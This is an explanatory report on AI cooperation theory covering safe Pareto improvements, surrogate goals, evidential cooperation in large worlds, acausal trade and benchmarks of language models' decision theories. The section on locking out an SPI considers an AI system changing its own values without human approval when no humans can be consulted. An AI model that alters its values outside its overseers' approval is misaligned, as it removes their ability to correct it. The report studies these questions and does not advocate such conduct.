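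| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last case, but this formula gives −4, which the countries can reach by tossing a coin between war and a pair of announcements.) Because the new game has the same structure as the old one, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries will make the same choices in it. If so, both do at least as well as before. But when both write "navy", they still go to war half the time. If the promise made that result harmless, the countries would have more reason to write "navy".

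Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that a computer can efficiently decide whether such an improvement exists when the promises can involve lotteries, as here. If the parties can only promise not to use certain actions, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If all the parties can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, and jointly promise to act on that, an SPI exists whenever their default play could end in an inefficient outcome.

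### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

An SPI is safe for a given set of original strategies, but parties may choose more aggressive strategies if they expect an SPI to make a collision less harmful. In the earlier example of dividing a pie of 100, each party could commit to demanding 60. If an SPI changes each party's payoff from a collision from −100 to 0, that commitment becomes less risky.

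| | Each party commits | Collisions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SPI | 6.7% of the time | 1 in 225 | 49.3 |
| SPI, demands unchanged | 6.7% | 1 in 225 | 49.8 |
| SPI, demands adjust | 20% | 1 in 25 | 48 |

Both parties gain from a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if they keep making the same demands as before, but if each adjusts its demands because failed negotiations are now less harmful, both end up worse off than if the SPI had never been available.

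A party may therefore refuse an SPI unless the other side can show that it isn't demanding more because of it. DiGiovanni considers two possible tests. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its counterpart hadn't taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires the agent to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't, passes only the first test. It is unclear which test a counterpart would insist on, and compliance with either is hard to verify because both depend on what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

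A party might also worry that others will stay out of the SPI and bargain harder against those who take part. DiGiovanni proposes offering the fallback outcome only to parties who don't do this. The 2024 paper's version makes the offer unconditionally, and he thinks it needs reworking because it invites exploitation. In Chicken, for instance, a driver who can count on the fallback risks only −20 by going straight, which is what they would lose by swerving anyway.

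Oesterheld has raised a different problem, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. Suppose Bob can send his usual agent, the same agent with a surrogate goal, or a tougher agent that never pays. Sending the agent with the surrogate goal is certain to be at least as good for him as sending the usual agent. But it may be worse than sending the tougher agent, and the guarantee doesn't justify using the usual agent as the baseline. DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with an SPI that improves on any programs the parties might choose. The 2024 paper attempts this, but its approach relies on a list of assumptions about what the parties believe.

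### Locking out an SPI

An earlier rule or commitment may make an SPI impossible even if everyone would want one. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, as a sensible precaution against misalignment, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then kills everyone who could give approval. The surviving system can no longer adopt a surrogate goal, however useful one would be in later conflicts. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the exception relies on the system to judge correctly whether a change of values is really a surrogate goal.

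Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares whether others carry out threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to provoke such threats with high demands. If an agent fixes its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect it, it has much less reason to moderate them.

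The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026. It plans to test whether current models:

- recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for one;
- fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help;
- misunderstand what an SPI is, or reason badly about other parties' incentives;
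- make a high-stakes decision without looking into such options, despite having the time and tools to do so.

Few results exist so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests and a benchmark still under construction, and says very limited capacity is holding the work back. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, mainly describes how to run the tests and what should count as a clear failure. He reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs even with a lot of context, but calls this evidence anecdotal. He also expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how much they would reveal about future systems.

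Critics can object that any AI system capable of starting a catastrophic conflict could also discover SPIs. DiGiovanni agrees that such systems will probably use SPIs without help, but worries that less capable systems, or the people in charge of them, will first make commitments that rule SPIs out. A more capable successor could then know exactly which SPI it needed and still be unable to use it. This reply is strongest for cases like the ban on changing values, where developers could keep the option open with little effort. It gives less reason to expect research to help if most of the commitments that rule out SPIs come from commitment races, which DiGiovanni concedes are hard to influence.

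## Spending resources on cooperation with correlated agents in a large universe

An agent may spend resources to benefit strangers it will never interact with, because it takes its own generosity as evidence of theirs. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), or multiverse-wide cooperation. An agent that wrongly rejects ECL may miss out on large gains, while one that wrongly accepts it, or applies it badly, could spend much of what it controls on other agents' values and get nothing back.

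### The argument and its premises

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike receive the same letter. Each can reply C, which gives every other player $2, or D, which gives $5 to the player who chose it. They can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Each player gets $5 if everyone replies D and $38 if everyone replies C.

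A causal agent replies D, just as it defects in the twin prisoner's dilemma. An evidential agent replies C if doing so makes each of the other 19 at least 14 percentage points more likely to reply C, since 0.14 × 19 × $2 is slightly more than $5. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation "superrationality".

On Earth, agents usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. Oesterheld therefore applies the idea to places we can't observe, using five premises:

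1. **A very large universe.** It contains a vast number of civilisations, most of them too far away to affect us or be affected by us.
2. **Similar reasoners.** Some of their members think about problems like this one much as the agent does, so its decision is evidence about theirs.
3. **A decision theory that counts this evidence.** EDT and FDT both do. CDT doesn't, and a causal agent has no reason to commit itself in advance either, because the distant reasoners aren't copies of its future self.
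4. **Different values with a wide reach.** The reasoners want different things, and each cares about what happens in the others' regions.
5. **Gains from compromise.** Each can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to its own.

Oesterheld illustrates the last premise with an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. It can produce 1 more unit of value by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant reasoners who also value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art lives in a world full of interesting things and neglected suffering. Both would gain if each worked on what the other values.

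### What an agent that accepted the argument would do

Oesterheld works out how much an agent should give in an idealised case. Suppose the decisions of n agents match perfectly. Each can produce b₁ units for itself, or b₂ units for each of k agents picked at random. If all of them choose to help, any one agent can expect help from n × k/n = k others. Helping is therefore better if:

k × b₂ > b₁

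The agent's own values get no special weight here. Offered 100 units for itself or 101 for one stranger, it helps the stranger.

An AI system that accepted this would run its part of the universe according to a weighted sum of many agents' values. It would use some of its matter and energy for things it didn't itself want, and work to find out what distant reasoners do want. It would even help reasoners who could never help it, because others who could help it may be following the same rule. It wouldn't check whether other agents cooperated. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* contrasts this with acausal trade, where an agent usually wants to verify what a particular partner does.

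In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden (2023) expects future decision-makers to be better placed than we are to act on the argument, because they will know more about which values exist and will be deciding what to do with large parts of the universe. He finds mostly modest implications for people today, and calls his conclusions speculative. For example, preventing human extinction from causes other than AI becomes slightly less urgent, since aliens might settle some of the space we left empty. He thinks this is unlikely to cut the value of such work by more than half. The effect is larger for work on making misaligned AI systems treat alien civilisations better, which could become about 1.5 to 10 times as valuable.

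### When giving pays

Suppose an agent can give up 10 units to help a distant reasoner's values, and the same help in return would be worth 30 to it. Let d be the difference between the probability of reciprocation if it gives and the probability if it doesn't. Giving is worth 30d − 10, so it pays only if d is above one-third:

- If d = 0.6, the agent gains 0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8.
- If d = 0.1, the agent loses 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7.

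In a large universe, our cooperating seems to lead many other agents to cooperate, even if correlations are rare and weak. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents aren't correlated with us at all, and that our cooperating raises the probability that each correlated agent cooperates by only one percentage point. If there are a billion correlated agents, we can still expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

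However, a larger universe also contains more agents who share the giver's values. If giving is evidence that they give too, each of their gifts costs those values 10 units. Suppose there are equally many distant agents with the giver's values and with the other values, all facing the same choice. The giver's own 10 units hardly matter in such a crowd, and giving pays if:

30 × d(other values) > 10 × d(same values)

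The threshold is again one-third, but it now applies to the correlation with agents who have different values divided by the correlation with agents who share the giver's values. If giving makes everyone 0.3 percentage points more likely to give, the ratio is 1 and giving is worthwhile. If it makes agents with the same values 60 points more likely to give and the others only 10 points, the net loss by the giver's values is 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 3 units for each pair of agents.

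Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, derives a general version of this condition. He sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances. When there are very many agents, a compromise benefits type t if:

Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain from type t′) ≥ p(t | t) × (loss from type t's own concessions)

The sum covers all the other types, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to some other agent being of type t′. Agents who aren't correlated with t drop out of the calculation, however many there are. The result depends on how the remaining weight divides between type t and the other types. The condition assumes that values add up across regions, so it doesn't cover someone who cares about average happiness in the whole universe.

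If an agent is certain that everyone else shares its values, it has nobody to trade with. Treutlein finds that the gains can shrink quickly as the weight on the other type falls. With two equally placed types, and utility that grows with the square root of spending in each region, the best compromise is as follows:

| Weight on the other type | Share each gives away | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
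| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As the weight shrinks, the gain falls roughly in proportion to the square of the weight, because each agent gives less and expects less in return. The gain falls more slowly if utility grows with the logarithm of spending.

### How much one choice reveals about strangers

An agent that overestimates how correlated its decisions are with those of other agents won't discover the mistake from experience, because it never sees whether they reciprocated. It has to estimate the correlations by reasoning alone.

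Finnveden guesses that his choices provide at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. One reason to put the figure high is that the argument for cooperating is much the same whatever one's values are. One reason to put it low is that any particular choice may mainly be evidence about agents especially similar to oneself, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity. If the figure were exactly 10% and both groups were equally large, the agent in the example should refuse to give up 10 units for a return of 30, because it would need a return of more than 100.

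*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide humans and early AI systems, and thinks the same probably goes for advanced superintelligences. Oesterheld expects wider correlations because an agent can use EDT whatever its values are. This makes it likely that EDT agents with different values exist, but doesn't settle how much one agent's choice reveals about the others.

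How much an agent's choice tells it about other agents also depends on its reasons for choosing. Oesterheld points out that acting for a particular reason tells you nothing about agents who don't care about that reason. Someone who gives because of ECL, for example, learns nothing about how those who reject ECL will act. An AI system that gives because its makers trained it to be generous learns little about how minds with a different history will act.

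Some distant agents might do the opposite of what the agent does, so that its giving made them less likely to give. Oesterheld expects few such agents, because evolution would not favor a mind that inverts its own conclusions. Negative correlations are also limited mathematically. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. More generally, he shows that among n agents, an average agent's covariances with all the others can't add up to less than −1/4, but can add up to as much as (n − 1)/4. He tentatively takes this as a reason to act as though positive correlations dominate. But positive correlations help the agent only if enough of them are with agents who have different values.

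### Counting the same evidence twice

An act stops being evidence for something once the agent knows what else explains the act. Oesterheld illustrates this with a lawn. If you know that a sprinkler has watered it, wet grass is no further evidence of rain. Suppose giving uses 10 units, and the agent gains 30 if its distant counterpart gives. The agent is at first 20% confident that the counterpart gives, but raises this to 75% after studying the argument and finding itself convinced. It would be 80% confident after giving and still 75% confident after refusing. Only the last 5 percentage points depend on the act, so giving loses an expected 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.5 units. An agent that attributes the whole rise from 20% to 80% to the act expects to gain 0.60 × 30 − 10 = 8 units.

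The agent might reply that refusing would lower its confidence by showing that agents who accept the argument don't follow it. It then has to estimate how much its confidence would drop and count only the difference between giving and refusing.

Direct information about other agents can remove the evidence that an agent's own choice provides about theirs. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player in Hofstadter's game is about to mail in her choice to cooperate when a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She can now learn almost nothing more about the others from her own choice, so she has no evidential reason to cooperate. If all the players hear such predictions, they all defect. An updateless player cooperates despite the prediction. Finnveden worries that people or AI systems could lose influence by learning too much too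 early, and suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

An agent can also be wrong to treat a billion correlated agents as a billion separate chances. Oesterheld argues that ECL is usually not a form of Pascal's mugging, because a small effect on each of a billion largely independent decisions makes it nearly certain that some of them change. But if all the decisions depend on one unknown fact about how minds reason, there might be a 1% chance that all billion agents follow the agent's choice and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number who follow is still 10 million, but the gift would most likely influence no one.

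### A commitment or a single act

"Deciding to cooperate" can mean committing to a general policy of cooperating with others who make the same commitment, or helping once in a particular situation. The two choices may be evidence about different things. An agent might reasonably think that adopting the policy raises the probability that distant reasoners adopt it by 60 percentage points, while a single gift raises the probability that they give by only 10. If a gift uses up 10 units and their giving is worth 30, an agent that applies the first figure to the gift expects to gain 8 units when it should expect to lose 7.

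Treutlein models ECL as a one-off decision, such as committing to a policy. He assumes that agents can bind themselves to the compromise and won't change it as they learn more about their situation. His results therefore don't show that an agent gains from an isolated gift. But a binding commitment would lock in the agent's early guesses about correlations and distant values. Finnveden also warns that people might make unwise commitments if they thought they were in a race.

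The agent also can't easily separate predicting the others from deciding what to do. As Treutlein notes, it has to work out what similar minds would do while they are working out the same thing about it. How it commits to responding to them may affect what it should expect of them. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's report, connected this problem with some of his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

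### Helping the wrong values

An agent that misjudges what distant reasoners want uses up resources on helping them but produces little that they value. Similar reasoners may well make similar mistakes about what it wants. Suppose each has only a 50% chance of identifying the other's values correctly, and a misdirected gift is worthless. The expected value of reciprocation falls from 30 to 15, so giving is worthwhile only if d is above two-thirds. Even the agent with d = 0.6 now has an expected loss of 1 unit.

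Oesterheld hopes to infer what distant agents value by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values, but says this provides only weak evidence. An agent's estimate of these values also depends on how it reasons from its own existence to what other minds are like, and philosophers disagree about how to do this.

Finnveden shows how much such estimates can matter. If ten times as many agents share someone's concern about suffering as share her vision of a good future, but they are half as correlated with her on average, work on reducing suffering becomes five times as valuable. If the two groups were equally common, it would become half as valuable. He is less sure that we should promote the values of distant misaligned AI systems, since their minds and situations probably differ more from ours. If we should, he finds it very difficult to work out which changes to the AI we build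 would be good by their standards.

### Choosing the wrong compromise

Agents who know each other's values still have to decide how much weight to give those values. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource in one region and Bob has 5 in another. Alice's payoff is the total amount the two spend on her values. Bob has diminishing returns in each region, so x units spent on his values in a region are worth √(2x) to him.

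| | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each spends everything on their own values | 10 | 3.16 |
| Each spends 1.85 on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's | 11.3 | 3.85 |

The second row is the Nash bargaining solution, which Treutlein thinks similar reasoners might settle on without communicating. He proves that, when the options vary smoothly, agents who use different weights always miss some possible gains. If Alice spent 3 on Bob's values and Bob spent 1 on them, Alice would get 11 and Bob would get 3.86. If each spent 2, Bob would get 4 and Alice would still get 11.

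The loss from such a mismatch is small here, but a badly chosen compromise rule can leave an agent worse off than if it had not cooperated. Oesterheld discusses a rule that scales each agent's utilities to the same variance and adds them up. Treutlein gives a case in which this rule makes one player give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3, although the other cannot help in return. He concludes that an agent should join a compromise only if, given its own beliefs, it expects to gain from it.

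The Nash solution may not hold among more than two agents, because some of them may do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating among themselves. Cooperation between two agents can also leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. An agent therefore has to predict which group its fellow reasoners will join, as well as which rule they will use.

### The cost of wrongly refusing

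With the original figures, an agent that refuses when d is 0.6 forgoes 8 units, and one that gives when d is 0.1 loses 7. If these are the only two possible values, the agent should give when it thinks 0.6 is more than about 47% likely. The two errors are about equally bad only because giving is all or nothing.

If the agent can choose how much to give, caution costs less. The next table uses the same square-root returns as before, and assumes that correlated agents all give the same share:

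| Share given away | Other type has 50% of the weight | Other type has 10% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2% | +10% | +0.6% |
| 10% | +26% | −1.6% |
| 50% | +41% | −21% |

Giving 10% captures well over half of the possible gain if the optimistic view is right, and loses little if it is wrong. An agent that relies on the optimistic view and gives half risks a much larger loss, which it might not be able to recover. However, the advantage of small gifts depends on the first units spent on a neglected value being worth the most. If each unit were worth the same regardless of how much the agents had already spent, and every agent could help either value equally well, the agents would gain nothing by trading.

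### Uncertainty about decision theory

An agent may also be unsure whether its decision theory should count acausal evidence. With one counterpart and d = 0.6, giving produces a net gain of 8 units according to EDT and a net loss of 10 according to CDT. An agent that weights each result by its confidence in that theory should give only if it is more than about 56% confident in EDT.

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that a large universe tips this balance. For an altruistic agent, each additional correlated decision-maker raises the stakes according to EDT but leaves them unchanged according to CDT. Suppose there are 1,000 distant agents with each set of values, and giving makes all of them 60 percentage points more likely to give. Then giving is worth:

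- According to EDT: 1,000 × 0.6 × (30 − 10) − 10 = 11,990
- According to CDT: −10

The agent should now give even if it is only 0.1% confident in EDT. MacAskill and colleagues defend the weaker claim that an agent should follow the theory with much higher stakes when its confidence in the two theories isn't very different, though they allow for significantly more confidence in CDT.

But an agent that follows the wager does what EDT recommends, which may be to refuse. If giving makes the agents with other values only 6 percentage points more likely to give, the value of giving under EDT is 1,000 × (0.06 × 30 − 0.6 × 10) − 10 = −4,210. Giving is then worse than refusing under both theories, and by a far larger margin under EDT. So a large universe can make the evidential view dominate without making cooperation worthwhile, and the agent still needs to know how much of its correlation is with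 agents who share its values and how much is with agents who don't.

One can also object that the wager favors a theory just because it implies higher stakes. Oesterheld's answer to the comparison with Pascal's mugging doesn't help here. A billion distant agents may give a billion chances of influencing someone, but their number doesn't make EDT more likely to be correct, and if EDT is wrong, all the resources spent on cooperating with them are wasted. A causal theorist may also deny that the two theories' stakes can be measured on one scale.

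The calculation is least secure in an infinite universe, which Treutlein considers the most likely setting for ECL. His model assumes a finite number of agents and finite payoffs. With infinitely many agents, the total gains and losses could both be infinite, and subtracting one from the other would give no definite answer. He thinks a solution to this general problem in ethics plausibly wouldn't change his conclusions, but he is more worried that an infinite range of agents and values might raise new difficulties.

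## Trading with agents known only by prediction

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other does in return. An agent practising ECL relies on its resemblance to many distant reasoners and needn't know what any one of them does. An acausal trader has a particular partner in mind, who may think differently from it. The trader needs a model of that partner and a reason to believe that the partner has a model of it. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* adds that the agent may have no direct evidence that the partner exists and may have to estimate how likely that is.

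### A trade between two universes

In LessWrong's example, time is the most valuable resource to agent T and space is the most valuable to agent S, but T runs in a universe with plenty of space and S in one with plenty of time. Suppose each universe is worth 10 units to the agent in it and 40 to the other agent. Each agent gets 10 if both use their universes for their own aims, and 40 if both use them for each other's aims, even though nothing passes between them.

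T might reason as follows:

1. S may exist, and would value what T can do with all this space.
2. S can predict whether T will serve S's aims.
3. S will serve T's aims only if it predicts that T will serve S's.
4. So S is more likely to pay if T pays, even though T can't cause anything in S's universe.

S reasons the same way about T. Let e be the probability that S exists, c the probability that S, if it exists, pays exactly when it predicts that T will pay, and a the probability that this prediction is right. T's average gain from paying is then:

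40 × e × c × (2a − 1) − 10

| What T should believe about S | T's average gain from paying |
|---|---|
| Certain to exist and trade, 90% accurate | +22 |
| Certain to exist and trade, 60% accurate | −2 |
| 50% likely to exist, certain to trade if so, 90% accurate | +6 |
| 50% likely to exist, 50% likely to trade if so, 90% accurate | −2 |
| Certain to pay whatever T does | −10 |
| Certain not to exist | −10 |

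T can also be wrong about what S believes. Suppose S exists but thinks T is only 20% likely to exist. Even if S could predict T perfectly, it would expect 0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2 from paying, so it doesn't pay. T then gets nothing back, however sure it is that S exists. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explored this kind of doubt in a 2017 toy model. As Treutlein describes it, the players have different values and are unsure whether the others exist, and the gains from trade depend on their beliefs.

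LessWrong suggests that an agent should scale its favours to the probability that the partner exists. This helps if the first units given are worth the most. But in the example above, every unit is worth the same, so halving the payment just halves the expected gain or loss.

### Predicting a partner who is predicting you

If T simulates S, and S is simulating T, the simulations nest without end. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that partners can avoid this more cheaply by writing out proofs about each other. One method uses a short result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "T and S both pay", and let □x mean "x is provable". Suppose T and S both pay if they can prove that x would be true if it were provable. The proof that they pay takes six lines:

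1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Anyone who can prove x can therefore prove the weaker statement too.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the rule that T and S follow.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of the statement in brackets.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The logic is sound, but line 3 is a claim about how both agents work, which T can't derive from logic. If T is wrong about S's rule, T can't learn anything about S from the proof.

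An agent might also be tempted to cheat at the last moment. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes two proof-searching programs on separate computers that print their answers at the same time. Each decides to cooperate after proving that the other will, but before the other has printed anything. Causally, each could then print "defect" without affecting the other. The answer given on LessWrong is that a capable partner would also have predicted the last-minute change, and wouldn't have kept its side of the trade. That answer depends on how accurately the partner predicts. In the example, T should keep its universe if S is less than 62.5% accurate, even if S is certain to exist and trade.

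### Paying a partner who never pays back

Nobody can enforce an acausal trade, even through reputation or retaliation. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) distinguishes a partner in the next room, whom the agent will interact with after both have decided, from one in the next universe, whom it will never interact with, and calls only the second case "fully" acausal. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to keep their side of the trade may discover the mistake when it meets a partner from the next room, but it could keep its own side forever if the partner is in the next universe. Armstrong had proposed a simple way to stop AI systems from making acausal trades, which works for the next universe but not for the next room.

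Language models give some idea of how a generous agent might fare with real partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason before answering. An agent that gave something to such a partner in the hope of a return would probably get nothing.

*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines how agents predict each other when they have no causal contact and their interests partly conflict. Chan thinks such interactions could be very important. Commenting on another researcher's experiment, Chan distinguishes being willing to cooperate with similar reasoners from having the additional, possibly quite advanced, abilities that different models would need to cooperate without causal contact. A model that simply expects others to reason as it does may cooperate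 while they defect. Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5, a 2025 model, is vulnerable to this, though thinking about superrationality seems to help some models avoid defecting against exact copies of themselves.

There is also evidence that correlation affects models' choices more than the other party's identity does. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. This is encouraging for trade between strangers, but a model that overestimates the correlation will give something up and get nothing in return.

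### Poor terms and the hazard of learning

Now suppose S exists and predicts T perfectly. A full exchange would leave each of them 30 better off. But S might offer only 30% of its universe in return for all of T's. T would give up 10 and get 12, a gain of 2, while S would gain 37. If S foresees that T will accept any deal with a positive gain, it has no reason to offer much more than 25%.

T would lose very little by refusing, so it could hold out for better terms, as a graded refuser does in the ultimatum game. But as in a commitment race, T has to fix its terms before it studies S. If it studies S first and finds the 30% offer already fixed, T has to adapt to it. Learning true facts about a partner can therefore make an agent worse off.

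An evidential agent also loses its reason to cooperate once it is certain what the other side will do, like the player in Hofstadter's game who hears the postal worker's predictions. If T were certain that S cooperates, it would keep its universe and expect 50 in total. S foresees this and doesn't cooperate, so T gets 10 instead of the 40 it could have had if it had known less. An updateless T would still cooperate, but S could impose poor terms on T if T's policy depended on S's offer.

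Deliberate ignorance has a price, though, because T also needs to know whether there is anyone to trade with. Suppose T is 25% confident that S exists and would trade on equal terms. Its options are then worth:

- Pay without finding out: 0.25 × 40 − 10 = 0
- Find out whether S is there, and pay only if it is: 0.25 × 30 = 7.5
- Find out, but end up accepting the 30% offer: 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

T could try to get most of the 7.5 by fixing its minimum terms before it investigates. If S has fixed incompatible terms, there is no trade and each keeps its 10. This failure is much milder than a crash in Chicken, because neither party can reach the other's universe. An agent therefore has little reason to hurry into acausal trades.

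### When the offer is a threat

The failure is no longer mild if S makes threats. S could threaten to produce 40 units of harm by T's standards in its own universe, instead of offering to produce 40 units of value. T's calculation gives the same result, because it depends only on the difference between what S does if T complies and what S does if T doesn't. If S is 90% accurate, complying still looks better by 22 units.

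As with extortion by a neighbour, T can tell a threat from a trade only by working out what S would have done by default, and here it must rely entirely on its own model of S. An agent known to return favours from distant agents may attract such threats, and S can make them without running any copies of T.

### Acausal normalcy

Critch, who has proved some theorems relevant to acausal trade, thinks people worry too much about this kind of one-on-one dealing. He believes the topic contains no powerful information hazards that survive careful reasoning. Some people have told him that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of people they know, and he blames this on a habit of dwelling on the worst possible trades.

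In Critch's example, humans value happy animals and a distant civilisation values beautiful paperclips. They could each make some of what the other wants, but Critch thinks it would be more efficient for humans to produce something that many civilisations value, so that many of them reward us at once. In the calculation above, if S is only 0.1% likely to exist, making what it wants loses almost the full 10 units. But if 1,000 such partners would each return 40 units for the same good, T can expect one of them to exist, and making that good is worth 22 units on average when predictions are 90% accurate.

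This doesn't help if T is wrong about all 1,000 for the same reason. A partner might also keep its 40 units because it has worked out that T will produce the good for the sake of the others.

Critch adds that civilisations can agree on norms and refuse to trade with those who break them. He calls the result an "acausal society", and thinks its norms would matter more than individual trades. A civilisation could discover these norms by asking what other reflective beings would also endorse, which he thinks moral philosophy has very roughly been doing all along.

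Critch expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side. On a cosmic scale, this would mean that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He also expects the norms to allow civilisations time to work them out, since everyone would probably want that. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey the norms automatically, and says the norms don't solve the problem of AI safety.

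### Objections to acausal normalcy

Wei Dai asked Critch why civilisations would settle on norms instead of working out their ultimate values and merging them into a single utility function. Critch replied that merging is itself risky and needs boundaries. If one party exaggerates its preferences a thousandfold and the merger adds everyone's utilities together, that party gets nearly everything it wants. If the merger instead multiplies the parties' gains, as the Nash solution does, the exaggeration changes nothing. The parties therefore need norms about how to merge, and when to refuse, before they merge. Those norms could be quite unlike the ones humans find normal.

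Dai's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that most of the acausal economy might consist of misaligned AI systems that other civilisations created by accident. He thinks humanity may well lose control of its own AI systems, and sees no reason to think we are unusual. Another commenter expects the most aggressive expanders to control the most resources, and so to have the most influence over the norms.

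Weak parties may also have little claim to protection. One commenter asked why aliens would respect our boundaries when we can offer them so little. According to LessWrong, acausal trade works only if the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger. The norms might still protect us if strong civilisations wanted protection from even stronger ones, but a civilisation confident that it had no superiors wouldn't need that bargain. Such a civilisation might also judge us by how we treat animals.

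It isn't clear who would belong to this society either. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* suggests the society might include everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and follow them, which would exclude exploiters. But members would still have to predict who was honest.

### Could anyone model such a partner?

Sceptics of acausal trade argue that no actual agent could know enough about its partners. LessWrong concedes that real agents may want complicated mixtures of resources, so an agent may be unable to conclude that any specific partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading. If T thinks S is 1% likely to exist and trade, and S would be 90% accurate, T needs a return of more than 1,250 units to justify giving up 10. For every partner T can imagine, it can also imagine one that wants the opposite, and it may have no good reason to think either more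 likely.

Even if S exists, it has to single out T among all possible agents and predict its behavior correctly. Proofs work well for predicting small programs whose decision rule is explicit, but may be infeasible for a large neural network. Humans are even further from having models that could make such predictions. A worried commenter on Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) describes having thought about the characteristics of an AI, an alien or a human "in a kind of general way", which is far too little to predict whether a particular mind would keep its side of a bargain.

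A defender can answer that a rough model may be enough. Economists can often predict broad features of an economy without modelling each person in it, and a superintelligence might similarly predict what most advanced civilisations want. One suggestion on LessWrong is that it may be enough to know that the other party is a powerful optimiser with certain goals and a use for resources. If one party could do best by defecting, so could the other, and both would end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But this argument assumes that the two parties will choose alike, which is what T needs to establish when S is unlike it.

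A commenter on *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?* (2026) argues that an agent's instances at different times and in different situations are already mostly coordinated, and that choosing a policy in advance lets the agent make good use of this. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't create coordination between strangers who have never thought about each other. To coordinate, they would have to start letting some shared computation, such as a contract, influence what they do, which probably means giving up some of the benefits of being updateless.

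The case for scepticism about acausal trade is strongest for humans and present-day AI systems, and weaker for a superintelligence that could survey many possible minds. But even if acausal trade is impossible, an agent can lose resources by believing in it, because T gives up resources when its model predicts that S will do the same, whether or not S exists.

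## What decision theories language models have, and how training changes them

An AI system can make any of these mistakes even if nobody chose a decision theory for it. Language models pick up views about decision theory from their training text, and developers then train them further by rewarding some behaviours over others. Researchers have begun to measure the resulting views, and one group has changed them through training.

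### Measuring a model's decision theory

The main tool is DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released in 2024. Some questions test capability, meaning whether a model can work out what CDT or EDT would recommend. Another 130 test attitudes, such as what the model itself would do or which theory it agrees with. Each attitude answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

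*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* summarises the first finding. Models that were better at decision theory, and more capable generally, were also more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since run the benchmark itself. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on its report on Claude Opus 4.7, describes a near-perfect trend in which a Claude model favours CDT less often as its understanding of decision theory improves. The trend is looser among OpenAI's models, and its cause is unclear.

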